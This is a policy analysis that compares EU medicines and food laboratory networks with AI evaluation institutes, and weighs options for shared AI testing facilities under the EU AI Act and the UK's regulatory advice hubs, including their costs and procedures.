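Under the European Union's system of mutual recognition, one member state's laboratory can test a batch of vaccine and the other states accept its result instead of repeating the test. AI institutes have no such system, although the Network's joint exercises were a step towards comparable results. Public laboratories for medicines and food have had decades to work out when to trust another country's result, and AI overseers could borrow some of their methods.

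### How medicines laboratories share work

An Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) is a public laboratory that tests medicines for a national authority, independently of the companies that make them. The European Commission and the Council of Europe decided to link these laboratories in 1994, according to Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen*. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, coordinates the laboratories' work.

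The network has almost 70 laboratories in more than 40 countries (Milne, 2025, *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*). All of them can take part in quality assurance, but only laboratories in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA) can take part in the joint control of medicines on the market, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *European laboratory cooperation* (2025). A laboratory can therefore improve with the network's help before anyone has to rely on its results. Taiwan's laboratory for biological medicines became an associate member in 2018, and its chemical laboratory passed the network's audit in 2024, according to 鄧 and 侯 (2025), two officials of Taiwan's medicines regulator.

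All the laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers areas such as staff competence, equipment and records. Specialists from elsewhere in the network check compliance in joint audits. EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories* reports 16 such audits in 2023 and 239 since 1997. In 2023, EDQM also ran ten proficiency tests, in which laboratories measure the same sample and compare their results.

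No laboratory can test everything, so some specialise. Milne recommends that at least two laboratories prepare to test each product, in case one has to stop. One of them can introduce a new method first and then train the other.

In 2023 the laboratories evaluated about 11,900 batches of vaccines and blood products for human use and screened about 12,460 pools of blood plasma. A separate programme for medicines already on sale completed about 1,300 testing projects, of which 3.4 per cent had at least one result outside the approved limits. The laboratories keep these results in a shared database that only they and health authorities can read.

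EDQM says the EU co-funds the network but doesn't give the amount. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual List of Grants 2025* includes a grant of €899,247 to EDQM, but that was for a project on medicines regulation in sub-Saharan Africa, so it doesn't show what the network costs.

More than 250 experts attended the network's annual meeting in Belgrade in May 2026, according to PIWet-PIB's *31st OMCL Annual Meeting in Belgrade, Serbia* (2026). At the meeting, the Polish laboratory discussed how well two rabies vaccines withstand heat, and it named the products and their manufacturer. By contrast, the AI institutes did not name the models in their largest joint exercise.

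### One vaccine batch from sample to sale

The first COVID-19 vaccine in the EU was BioNTech/Pfizer's Comirnaty, and Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut was the first laboratory to release a batch. Before a laboratory can test batches, the manufacturer has to choose it and teach it the test methods. This normally takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023). During the pandemic, laboratories did it in a few months, and in one case in four weeks. They also had to invest in preparing for vaccines that might never reach the market.

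A batch then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer sends some of the filled vials to its own quality department and some to the public laboratory, and both start testing.
2. For an mRNA vaccine, the public laboratory checks the appearance, identity, potency and integrity of the product. The manufacturer runs a much longer list of tests.
3. The manufacturer sends its production records and results. The laboratory compares them, along with its own results, with the limits in the vaccine's marketing authorisation.
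4. If everything complies, the laboratory issues a certificate. The law allows 60 days, but this step usually takes one to seven working days because the laboratory has already finished its tests.
5. The manufacturer sends the certificate to each country where it wants to sell the batch, and may go ahead unless that country objects within seven working days.

Germany adds a national release decision, but German law requires the authority to grant it if another member state has tested the batch and found that it complies. EU law lets each state decide whether to require this kind of testing, but a state can't reject another state's result and test the batch again.

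The EU authorised Comirnaty on 21 December 2020. The first batch received its certificate on 22 December, according to Milne and colleagues, or on 23 December, according to Sediri-Schön and colleagues, who work at the German institute. In 2021, eleven laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine and about 3,600 batches of other vaccines for the whole EEA.

In one early batch of COVID-19 vaccine, a public laboratory found that some vials were less potent than the authorisation allowed. Regulators rejected part of the batch, and the manufacturer improved its own testing, which had apparently missed the problem. Such rejections are rare, but a single batch can contain millions of doses.

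Manufacturers choose the laboratory, so they might be tempted to take a failed batch to a more lenient laboratory. To prevent this, the network tells all its members about every failure. It also tells them when a batch fails a test and the manufacturer withdraws it before the laboratory can issue a formal verdict.

Countries outside the EEA can choose whether to accept the network's certificates. This includes Canada, Australia and the UK, whose authorities exchange confidential information with the network. Many countries do rely on the certificates, and more than half of the COVID-19 batches that the network had released by July 2022 went outside the EEA. Milne and colleagues point out that repeat testing uses up doses and time, and that an inexperienced laboratory may fail a good batch.

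### What Denmark gives and receives

The Danish laboratory had the equivalent of 32 full-time staff in 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). One small country's medicines laboratory therefore had about as many staff as UK AISI had technical researchers in May 2024.

Denmark contributed to two European market studies. For one, it collected 29 products containing the cancer drug lenalidomide and 23 samples of the active ingredient, tested them and reported the results to EDQM. Its chemists helped measure new reference materials, which other laboratories use to calibrate their tests. Its laboratory also supplied experts to the groups that write Europe's quality standards for medicines, and helped run a four-day workshop on checking computer systems.

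In return, other laboratories tested six products for Denmark. The Danish laboratory called in 229 products for checks itself, so the direct saving in laboratory work seems modest. Denmark may gain more from accepting vaccines that other countries have tested and from checking its own measurements. The laboratory's results were satisfactory in all six numbered EDQM proficiency tests it reports for 2025. In a separate test for particle contamination, its first result was outside the limits, and it got an acceptable one only after investigating.

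The Danish laboratory found something wrong in 61.8 per cent of its checks, mostly in labels and documents, and none of these faults came from the laboratory analyses. But practical work helped it find errors in the paperwork. In one approved method, the reference substance could not dissolve fully in the stated amount of solvent, so the data supporting the method were wrong. The manufacturer's laboratory was already using more solvent without approval. In *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*, Keitel, then EDQM's director, argues that doing experiments keeps public laboratories' expertise independent of manufacturers. The solvent case supports her, because someone who only read the approved method could easily have missed the fault.

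### Reference laboratories for food

The food system is more hierarchical. Regulation (EU) 2017/625, the EU's law on official food controls, sets up three kinds of laboratory:

- **EU reference laboratories** each cover one subject, such as a particular group of bacteria. They provide methods and reference materials, train national staff and run proficiency tests.
- **National reference laboratories** pass this knowledge on and test the performance of laboratories in their own country.
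- **Official laboratories** analyse the samples that food inspectors collect. They generally need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that the medicines laboratories use.

An official laboratory has to take part in proficiency tests when a reference laboratory asks it to. If it performs badly and doesn't correct the problem in time, the authorities must withdraw its official status, at least for the tasks concerned.

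Poland's national reference laboratory for trichinellosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, runs such tests for laboratories that inspect meat. *Validation Parameters of the Magnetic Stirrer Method for Pooled Sample Digestion* traces the main problems with one method to how laboratories take samples, follow the protocol and use their equipment. The reference laboratories test people as well as methods because a sound method can still give bad results if people use it incorrectly.

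The best-known case of joint food testing began in January 2013, before the current regulation. During routine monitoring, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland found horse DNA in 37 per cent of the beef burgers it had bought from shops, according to *Four years post-horsegate*. In MerrionStreet's *Coveney welcomes EU equine test results*, the Irish government credits this discovery with exposing a problem across Europe. On 19 February, EU countries agreed on a common testing plan. They looked for horse DNA in beef products and for phenylbutazone, a veterinary painkiller that is illegal in food animals, in horse meat. The European Commission published these results:

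| Tests | Number | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse DNA, by authorities, 2013 | 4,144 | 193 | 4.66% |
| Phenylbutazone, by authorities, 2013 | 3,115 | 16 | 0.51% |
| Horse DNA, by food companies, 2013 | 7,951 | 110 | 1.38% |
| Horse DNA, by authorities, 2014 | 2,622 | 16 | 0.61% |

Governments had the 2013 results by mid-April, about eight weeks after agreeing on the plan. Tests cost around €400 each. EUbusiness (2013) gives an estimated total of €2.5 million and reports that the Commission paid 75 per cent. The remainder would average about €23,000 for each of the 27 countries, which is very little for Europe-wide results.

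The authorities found horse more than three times as often as the companies did. This is a good reason not to rely on company results alone, though it doesn't show that the companies' tests were poor, because the two groups may have sampled different products. The fall in 2014 is hard to attribute to the tests, since the scandal itself gave companies a strong reason to check their suppliers.

Laboratories also needed a threshold for a positive result, because a factory that handles both horse and beef may leave harmless traces of horse in its beef. A set of 3,432 tests reported in The Analytical Scientist's *DNA Horse Play* used a limit of 1 per cent, a practical compromise meant to separate deliberate substitution and serious contamination from traces.

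### How to score a laboratory

In a proficiency test, the organiser sends portions of the same material to several laboratories, which measure it without knowing the right answer. Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

- z = (laboratory result − reference value) / allowed spread

Suppose a tablet contains 100 milligrams of a drug, a laboratory measures 102.5, and the allowed spread is 1 milligram. The score is (102.5 − 100) / 1 = 2.5. By the usual rule, scores from −2 to 2 are satisfactory, scores of 3 or more in either direction are unsatisfactory, and scores between those ranges are questionable. This laboratory's score is questionable, so it should look for a cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

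One questionable score is weak evidence against a laboratory. If the allowed spread matches the normal variation among competent laboratories, a competent laboratory will still score outside the satisfactory range about one time in 20. Over six tests, it has roughly a one in four chance of at least one such score. Repeated scores outside the range are more worrying, especially if they are all in the same direction.

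The organiser may know the reference value because it prepared the sample. Otherwise, it can use a consensus of the participants' results. In 2025, for example, 28 medicines laboratories received unidentified tablets. The Danish laboratory correctly identified the antibiotic doxycycline, and its measurement of the amount was satisfactory because it was within 10 per cent of the consensus. The permitted difference depends on how much accuracy the organiser thinks the work requires.

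### The same calculation for an AI test

If five AI institutes gave the same model the same 200 questions and reported scores of 58, 62, 64, 66 and 75 per cent, the middle score, 64, could serve as the reference value. The institute that reported 75 would be 11 points above it, but nobody has agreed how far scores may differ from the reference value.

If the institutes allow only for chance variation in the model's answers, the spread might be 2 points, which gives a z-score of 5.5. With a spread of 5 points the z-score is 2.2, and with 6 points it is 1.8. The same result is therefore unsatisfactory, questionable or satisfactory depending on the spread, which the institutes would have to choose.

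The reference value is a deeper problem, because a model's score depends partly on the tester. A tablet contains the same amount of drug however skilled the chemist is, but better prompts and tools can raise a model's score. The institute that reported 75 per cent may have found abilities that the others missed. If the test measures a dangerous capability, that institute's result is probably the most important of the five, yet a z-score based on the consensus would rank it as the worst laboratory.

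The sample may not be stable either, since a company can change the model behind its online service between one institute's test and the next. An open-weight model avoids this because every institute can download the same file. The organiser could also create a known reference value by planting a fault. For example, it could build an agent that leaks a password in exactly 30 of 200 tasks, then ask the institutes to measure how often it leaks.

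Grading is probably the easiest place to start, because recorded answers don't change. In the Network's second exercise, Japanese reviewers rejected about 20 per cent of one model's answers, and the judge model rejected about 10 per cent. With the reviewers' figure as the reference value and an allowed spread of 2 percentage points, the judge model would get a z-score of −5. An institute that relied on the judge model would learn of the problem before using it in a real case. However, the reference value would have to come from a panel, since human reviewers also disagree with one another.

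### What AI overseers could copy

Writers on AI oversight have drawn on examples from other fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws on the inspection of financial auditors, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* draws on the US standards system. The case for copying medicines and food laboratories is an inference from how they work, since they were not designed for AI.

Joint audits should carry over to AI most easily, because they examine a laboratory and its procedures, whatever it tests. Visitors from another institute could check how evaluators isolate agents, keep logs and validate their graders. They might have asked UK AISI why nobody was monitoring its cyber tests in July 2026, although visitors who used the same settings in their own tests might have seen nothing unusual. An audit team would benefit from at least one member from outside AI, such as a computer security specialist.

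AI institutes could also copy the rule on withdrawn batches. If a company stopped a voluntary test after seeing bad early results, the institute would tell its partners, so the company could not quietly look for a more lenient tester. This would require confidentiality agreements that let institutes share this information. Companies might then refuse voluntary tests, so the rule would work best where testing is compulsory.

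Specialised centres with a backup make sense for AI too. One institute could lead on testing for cyber attacks and another on testing in African languages, as long as a second team could take over each task. The second team should sometimes run the whole test itself, because AI tests contain faults that someone reading the documentation may miss, as the solvent error was easy to miss on paper.

### Where the comparison breaks down

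The greatest difference is access. In most EU countries a manufacturer can't sell a batch of vaccine without a certificate, so it has to supply samples, records and methods. Milne and colleagues describe some COVID-19 manufacturers as very reluctant to share information, but they had a strong reason to comply. AI institutes mostly depend on developers' goodwill for access, and a common quality standard would not change that.

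The two kinds of test also answer different questions. A batch test checks whether a product matches a version that regulators have already approved. The evidence that the COVID-19 vaccines worked and were safe came from clinical trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants each. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI are more like the trials because they try to find out what a new product can do. Nobody has an approved version to compare it with, or a limit that all countries accept. The closest AI equivalent of a batch test would be to check that the model a company is selling is the one overseers evaluated. That check would be useful because models change so often, but it would not show whether the evaluation was any good.

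Speed is another obstacle. The medicines laboratories normally have at least a year to learn a method, while UK AISI and US CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The laboratories prepared quickly for COVID-19 vaccines because manufacturers shared their methods before approval and staff already knew how to test vaccines. AI institutes could prepare in the same way if developers gave them early access, but their methods would still be new. Milne says that a public laboratory needs to check that it can carry out the manufacturer's validated method, but not to validate the method again. AI overseers can't safely assume that a developer's tests are valid, given how many faults OpenAI found in well-known ones.

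Mutual recognition of AI test results therefore seems premature for the Network as a whole. Its members could start with the looser arrangement that Canada and Australia have with the European laboratories, in which they exchange confidential results and each country decides whether to rely on them. Binding recognition is more realistic inside the EU, where regulators all apply the AI Act, which also provides for common testing structures. Even there, it would be safest to start with narrow questions that have a stable sample and an agreed limit, as the search for horse meat did.

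## Setting up shared AI testing facilities

The AI Act's common testing structures could give small European regulators the engineers and equipment they cannot afford alone, but most of this capacity has not yet been built. The EU has spent far more on facilities that help companies develop AI products, and its AI Office has looked to outside contractors for much of its evaluation work.

### What Article 84 requires

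Article 84 of the EU AI Act is only two paragraphs long. It takes most of its content from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on checking products that are already on sale. Article 21(6) of that law gives testing facilities three tasks:

- They test products at the request of market surveillance authorities, the European Commission or the Union Product Compliance Network, a forum of national product regulators.
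- They give that forum independent technical or scientific advice.
- They develop new techniques and methods of analysis.

Article 84 applies this list to AI and expands who can ask for advice. The first task is the most valuable to a small authority, which could send in a suspicious product and get back the test results.

The 2019 law also has rules about the facilities. They must have accreditation, a formal check of their competence, and they may work only for public bodies. National facilities must be public, but authorities remain free to use any other laboratory. But Article 84 refers only to the list of tasks, so it isn't certain that these other rules cover AI. The Commission has assumed that at least one of them does. EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, which reproduces a 2024 funding call, says the AI structures should serve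 only authorities and other government bodies. This rule is sensible because it stops a laboratory from testing a product for a regulator after the manufacturer has paid it to improve the same product.

### Progress by December 2026

The Commission does not seem to have designated any structure by December 2026, four months after the duty took effect, so there is no operator yet and no public budget for one.

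The rules for ordinary products suggest how the Commission might choose AI testing facilities. Under the EU's designation procedures, it invites public laboratories to express interest and regularly reviews its choices. It can also designate one of its own laboratories. The consolidated text of the 2019 law allows the EU to pay for setting up and running such facilities but leaves the amount to the annual budget (European Union, 2024).

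Preparations began early with a small pilot, for which a 2024 call offered €1.5 million over 24 months. The winner would work out how to test whether AI systems comply with the AI Act, try the approach on some systems and train regulators' staff. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, it would also deliver a validated set of testing tools and recommendations for permanent facilities. The listing doesn't name a winner and gives only an estimated date, January 2025, for signing the grant agreement. A pilot that started then would finish in early 2027, about six months after the Commission was supposed to have a facility to designate.

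A newer plan may overtake the pilot. On 7 July 2026 the Commission adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI with a dedicated call to set up evaluation at EU level, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*. The resulting body could become an Article 84 structure, or it could be separate and compete with that structure for the same engineers.

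### How the 2026 amendment changed the work

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended much of the AI Act, but not Article 84. It did change what a testing structure would be needed for.

It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until the rules apply, a facility cannot test whether a product breaks them. The delay gives the Commission more time to prepare, though it also makes the work less urgent.

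The amendment also moved some of the most technically demanding cases to the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks). It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these systems can ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. National authorities still oversee most other systems, including those that smaller companies build on someone else's model.

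When the AI Office is responsible for a high-risk system that needs an outside check before sale, the Commission must hand the testing to notified bodies, which are organisations approved to check products against EU law. The company pays the notified body directly, but the body works on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the job immediately if the work is poor. An Article 84 structure would therefore mainly test products that are already on the market.

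The AI Act already creates one such task. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An image generator can break the ban even if its maker never intended this use, provided that the result is foreseeable and reproducible without major technical changes and the safeguards are inadequate. To establish this, an authority needs someone to try to produce such images many times, in the ways an ordinary user might, because the company's documents can't settle the question.

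This would be a good first job for a shared facility, because authorities in all 27 countries need the same test. A parallel ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material adds a legal reason to concentrate the work. The amendment's recitals allow for legitimate testing, but the exemption depends on national law. It makes little sense for dozens of small teams to each arrange the legal cover, secure storage and staff support that testing for this material requires.

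### Facilities built for companies

The EU already has four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), for farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. They serve different customers from the Article 84 structures, despite the similar names.

The four projects began on 1 January 2023, according to SwissCore's *Testing facilities serving EU innovation*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the Commission, more than half of the member states and 128 partners backed them with about €220 million. That is an average of €55 million per facility, and the total is almost 150 times the budget of the Article 84 pilot. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pilot was supposed to plan a service and the TEFs provide one. Even so, it indicates that the EU has put the kind of testing the TEFs provide first.

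Each testing and experimentation facility (TEF) is a network of sites. The farming facility has main sites in Italy, Germany and France and smaller ones in Poland, Belgium, Sweden and Austria, while the health facility has 39 partners in eight countries. The European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities* describes support for integration, testing, validation and demonstration. A company might bring a weeding robot to a test farm, or have a partner evaluate a diagnostic tool before seeking permission to sell it.

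Any organisation in Europe that develops AI or robotics products can apply, according to LNE, France's national testing laboratory. LNE coordinates the French partners in three of the four testing and experimentation facility (TEF) projects. Subsidies are for start-ups and other small companies in the EU whose product is between a working prototype and a finished system. The Commission wants at least one new TEF for generative AI. Tikopro's *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions* describes the new facility's purpose as helping European innovators move products out of the laboratory.

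There seems to be no public case of a market surveillance authority using a testing and experimentation facility (TEF) to enforce the law. The closest link to enforcement is that TEFs can support regulatory sandboxes, but companies enter those voluntarily and want to pass.

An authority could still hire a TEF partner, since the 2019 law lets it choose its laboratory. Hiring one might be the only practical way to get a suitable site for testing a robot. But the partner may have advised the manufacturer, so the authority should first ask for a list of past customers. If the public-bodies-only rule applies to AI, a TEF would have to separate its work for regulators from its work for companies to become an Article 84 structure.

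### Singapore and the United States

Singapore organises testing for companies more cheaply. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, matches organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. A pilot earlier that year paired 17 organisations with 16 testers. The government provides introductions and guidance instead of a laboratory, and it learns which tests work on real products. Companies volunteer, so the sandbox resembles a Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) more than an enforcement service. A regulator could use the same matching method, but it would have to choose the tester itself and receive the full results.

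The US AI Safety Institute, now US CAISI, launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 to serve the government. Specialists from bodies such as the defence, energy and homeland security departments work together on tests for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and cyber attacks. The energy department's national laboratories already have secure computers and staff cleared to handle nuclear secrets, which an AI institute would need years to build up.

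TRAINS is a good model for testing AI on dangerous subjects, but it cannot order a company to change a product. Much of its subject matter is also secret, so a consumer regulator could hardly use its findings in a public case.

### Buying evaluations instead

The AI Office has tried a third approach, contracting out the work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five covered types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and risks that arise from how society uses AI. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents. The average lot was worth about €1.5 million, as much as the Article 84 pilot.

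Contracts suit an office that needs several rare kinds of expertise quickly, because a biosecurity group can start work before a public laboratory could hire a biologist. The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to appoint outside experts and auditors, and to borrow staff from national authorities if those authorities agree.

When the AI Office hires contractors to run tests, their staff may take what they learned with them when the contract ends, and specialist firms often also work for AI companies. The office can reduce these risks by requiring contractors to disclose those clients and hand over all code, logs and test questions. It also needs its own engineers to rerun the tests, because otherwise it can't tell whether the tests it bought are good.

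### One laboratory, a network or contracts

A central laboratory has large fixed costs, so its cost per test depends on how many tests it runs. In an example with invented figures, a laboratory costs €5 million a year to keep open and each test adds €20,000, while a contractor charges €120,000 per test.

| Tests per year | Laboratory's cost per test | Contractor's price per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €520,000 | €120,000 |
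| 20 | €270,000 | €120,000 |
| 50 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| 100 | €70,000 | €120,000 |

The laboratory is cheaper only if it runs more than 50 tests a year. With the high-risk rules postponed, European authorities may not request that many before 2028, so a laboratory that opened now could have expensive equipment sitting idle.

A network of existing laboratories avoids most of this cost, because each has other work when there are no AI cases. The medicines laboratories work this way, and Article 84 allows more than one structure. However, nobody may take responsibility for a product that crosses specialities. A voice-controlled medical robot might need a hospital laboratory, a speech specialist and a security team, and each could approve its own part even though the robot as a whole is unsafe. One member of the network therefore has to lead each case and sign the final report.

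The best arrangement for the EU for now is probably a small network of public laboratories with a permanent coordinating team, plus outside contracts for subjects that come up rarely. If requests for one kind of test become frequent, the network can bring that work in-house.

### Requesting a test and setting priorities

Under the borrowed list of tasks, individual authorities can request tests directly, but journalists, campaigners and independent auditors cannot. A watchdog that finds an image generator producing illegal pictures has to persuade an authority to take up the case. This restriction keeps the facility from being overwhelmed with requests, but a well-documented complaint could go untested if no one at the authority understands it. The facility could help by advising authorities on which complaints deserve a test.

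Authorities without technical staff may also send too few requests, or vague ones such as "check whether this system is safe". They could use a short form to state which legal rule the product may have broken, what decision depends on the result, and the deadline.

When a facility receives more requests than it can run, the largest members can easily crowd out the others. Suppose a facility can run 40 tests a year. Five small authorities request four each and a large one requests 20, so every request is met. The next year the large authority requests 80, while the small ones still request four each. If the facility selects requests at random, each small authority gets fewer than two tests on average.

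The 2019 law does not say how to decide which tests come first. The Union Product Compliance Network can identify common priorities, but its decisions are only recommendations. The host country may also expect special treatment if it pays the laboratory's staff. It would be fairer to guarantee each member a few tests, assign the rest by how serious the danger is, and publish a list of which tests are waiting and why.

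### Getting hold of the model

A testing facility has no power to demand a model, so the authority requesting the test usually has to obtain it. The European Union's 2019 law gives authorities two useful ways to do this.

They can demand documents, data and access to embedded software when they need it to check compliance. They can also acquire samples under a cover identity and take them apart to look for violations. For an online image generator, an investigator could open an ordinary customer account without revealing who is behind it, so the company could not give the laboratory a specially cautious version.

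Testing through a customer account shows the facility what the public gets, but not the filters or instructions behind it. Official access can reveal those, but the company decides what the facility sees. The facility should therefore run some of the same prompts through both. If the official version refuses 95 per cent of them and the customer version refuses 60 per cent, the authority has a reason to ask what the company changed.

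If the company is in another country and an authority can't get the information itself, it can ask its counterpart in the country where the company can be compelled to provide it. The counterpart generally has to respond within 30 days. The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can order a company to provide access and explanations, and to preserve data. If the company defies a formal demand for information, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

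These powers help only if authorities use them. A facility that relies on free accounts, computing credits or engineers from the companies it tests will find it hard to publish results that damage those companies. Authorities should pay the normal price for access and keep a version of each test that they can run without the company's help.

### Results as evidence

The 2019 law lets authorities use any finding as evidence in their investigations, whatever its format. A shared facility's report would therefore be admissible, though not necessarily convincing.

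The company has a right to know the exact grounds for a decision against it. Except in urgent cases, it also gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. A score alone would not be enough to support the decision, so the facility needs to keep full logs, the test date and the account settings, in case an online model has changed by the time of the hearing.

The facility also has to state what a negative result means. If 300 attempts to make an illegal image all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an app with a million such attempts a month could produce up to 10,000 illegal images a month. The authority, not the laboratory, must decide whether the safeguards are legally adequate.

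Keeping test questions secret conflicts with the company's need to see the evidence against it. The facility could disclose the questions it used for the case, retire them, and later use a second set to check whether the company fixed the fault or only its system's answers to the disclosed questions.

A single faulty test report could quickly remove a lawful product from all 27 EU markets. If one country restricts a product and no other authority reaches the opposite conclusion, authorities elsewhere in the EU must also take the necessary measures. When a test could lead to a ban, a second laboratory should repeat at least the decisive part of it.

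### Paying for the tests

Facilities under the 2019 law charge for their work, and the EU may subsidise it. Member states can let their authorities recover the full cost of a case, including testing, from a company that broke the rules. The AI Office can do the same, including for the cost of its staff and equipment.

This is fair, but the income is unreliable. If the laboratory in the example runs 50 tests a year, it costs €6 million. If a fifth of those tests find violations, and their average cost is the same as for the rest, the authorities can recover at most €1.2 million. The remaining €4.8 million pays for testing products that passed, which is also part of the job. Fines collected by the AI Office don't cover the shortfall either, because they go into the general EU budget.

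A laboratory funded by costs recovered from companies whose systems fail its tests would have a reason to find fault. If companies instead pay for every test and can choose the tester, a laboratory has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. Charging authorities high fees would deter the small ones that most need help, and the equipment would stand idle.

The EU would do best to pay for the laboratory's staff and equipment through a multi-year grant and charge authorities little or nothing for a basic number of tests. Authorities could still recover costs from offending companies, but the money should go back to the common budget so that the laboratory's income doesn't depend on what it finds.

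## Setting up one expert team for several regulators

A regulator that sends a product to a shared laboratory still needs someone who can decide what to test and explain the result. Small regulators often have nobody who can do this. One solution is a hub, a single team of experts that works for all of them. The UK had a detailed plan for a hub in 2022 but does not seem to have carried it out, while France has had a working one since 2020.

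### The Alan Turing Institute's proposal

The British plan comes from the report that Aitken and colleagues wrote for the Alan Turing Institute at the request of the government's Office for AI. The researchers wanted to measure how ready every UK regulator was for AI, but nobody had a complete list of UK regulators, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The researchers compiled their own list, ranging from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses. They then interviewed staff at large, medium-sized and small regulators.

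Regulators of every size said they were seriously short of skills and money, coordinated poorly with each other, and struggled to hire and keep experts. Most often, they said their own organisations had no reliable way to take in knowledge about AI and pass it on to the staff who needed it. Many blamed weak senior leadership. A hub can't fix this alone, because easier access to technical advice will do little for a regulator whose managers don't know how to use it.

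The interviewees unanimously opposed a single regulator for AI. They also rejected a support unit inside government, which might threaten their independence, and found existing forums too narrow and too poorly funded. Aitken and colleagues therefore proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub at a politically independent research institution. Membership would be voluntary, with strong incentives to join, and the hub would have to be useful to small regulators as well as large ones. It would have eight functions:

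- bring regulators together to work on important AI issues
- keep up with how regulated companies use AI
- map risks, find gaps in regulation and look out for future problems
- develop ideas for new regulatory approaches
- build prototypes and shared AI tools for regulators
- train regulators' staff
- build up experts and technical resources that regulators can share
- put regulators in touch with industry and civil society

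Only the shared tools and shared experts would directly help a regulator with technical work on a case. Most of the other functions involve exchanging knowledge, which is easier to organise but leaves a regulator that has no engineers no better off.

The proposed host was an established centre of excellence in AI, which the Alan Turing Institute is. The institute therefore had a stake in this conclusion, but the regulators' reasons for wanting a neutral host are convincing. Many regulators saw academic institutions as a safe place to speak openly.

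In early 2024, Thomas and Krook reported in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean* that the government had cited the research in its white paper on AI regulation. The government had promised £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools, compared with £80 million for nine new AI research centres. It was also planning a central function to support regulators, despite the interviewees' doubts about such a unit. The Alan Turing Institute was turning its research into a self-assessment tool, which can help a small regulator recognise that it needs an engineer but not find one.

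### An advice service for companies

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) links four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. In April 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot for companies. A company whose new product raised questions for at least two of the regulators could get free, informal advice that was not legally binding.

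The hub's answers came from policy and legal specialists, who sometimes lacked IT support. The hub did not lend technicians to investigations. The pilot is still useful evidence for overseers because the DRCF published how long the joint work took and what it cost.

The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports 30 applications to the hub. The hub gave full answers to 9 applicants and partial help to another 11. The remaining 10 did not meet the criteria or dropped out for reasons such as losing contact. Accepted applicants waited between 93 and 169 days, although the target was eight weeks (56 days).

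Each answer began with a conversation to refine the question, since some applicants didn't know the rules well enough to ask a useful one. One regulator then led the drafting, with contributions from up to three others. Finally, every regulator involved had to approve the text through its own procedure. Directors from all four met every fortnight to settle problems.

The DRCF attributes the delays partly to these different approval procedures. Scheduling meetings with applicants also took time, and some questions concerned guidance that the regulators were still writing. The DRCF does not say how much each cause contributed, but the pilot is consistent with the earlier queueing example, in which joint approval cancels most of the time that pooling saves. The work sped up as staff became more comfortable showing each other early drafts, because they discovered disagreements sooner.

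### What the pilot cost

The pilot cost £1,269,248 in total, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 applicants it helped. The figure falls considerably if it leaves out costs that a permanent service would not have to pay for every answer:

| Costs included | Amount | Average per applicant helped |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including set-up | £1,269,248 | £63,000 |
| The year of operation | £1,013,239 | £51,000 |
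| Staff during that year | £803,498 | £40,000 |

Setting up the hub cost £256,009, most of which a permanent service would pay only once. Another £209,741 went on marketing, videos, the website, travel and an outside evaluation. The staff were also learning to work together, and they published eight anonymised case studies that other companies could use. But partial help and full answers count equally in the average, so a full answer probably cost more than the average.

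Even £40,000 is a lot for informal advice. The hub had few applicants, and much of its staff cost would probably have been the same with more. If the same people could have helped 40 applicants, the staff cost would have been £20,000 per applicant. But attracting applicants was hard. The hub received only 30 applications in its whole year, despite a marketing campaign that produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn.

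The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot, and the results were favourable. Companies said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money. One made the UK a priority market after getting advice. The evaluators also praised the hub's management and found that regulators had gained confidence in each other. These findings rely heavily on interviews with people who ran or used the service, so they are better evidence that participants valued it than that it was worth the money.

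The evaluators recommended a modest expansion. Some of their suggestions, such as sorting questions by topic and separating simple ones from complex ones, should speed up answers. They also suggested making the eight-week target more flexible, which would help the hub meet the target more often but would not reduce waiting times.

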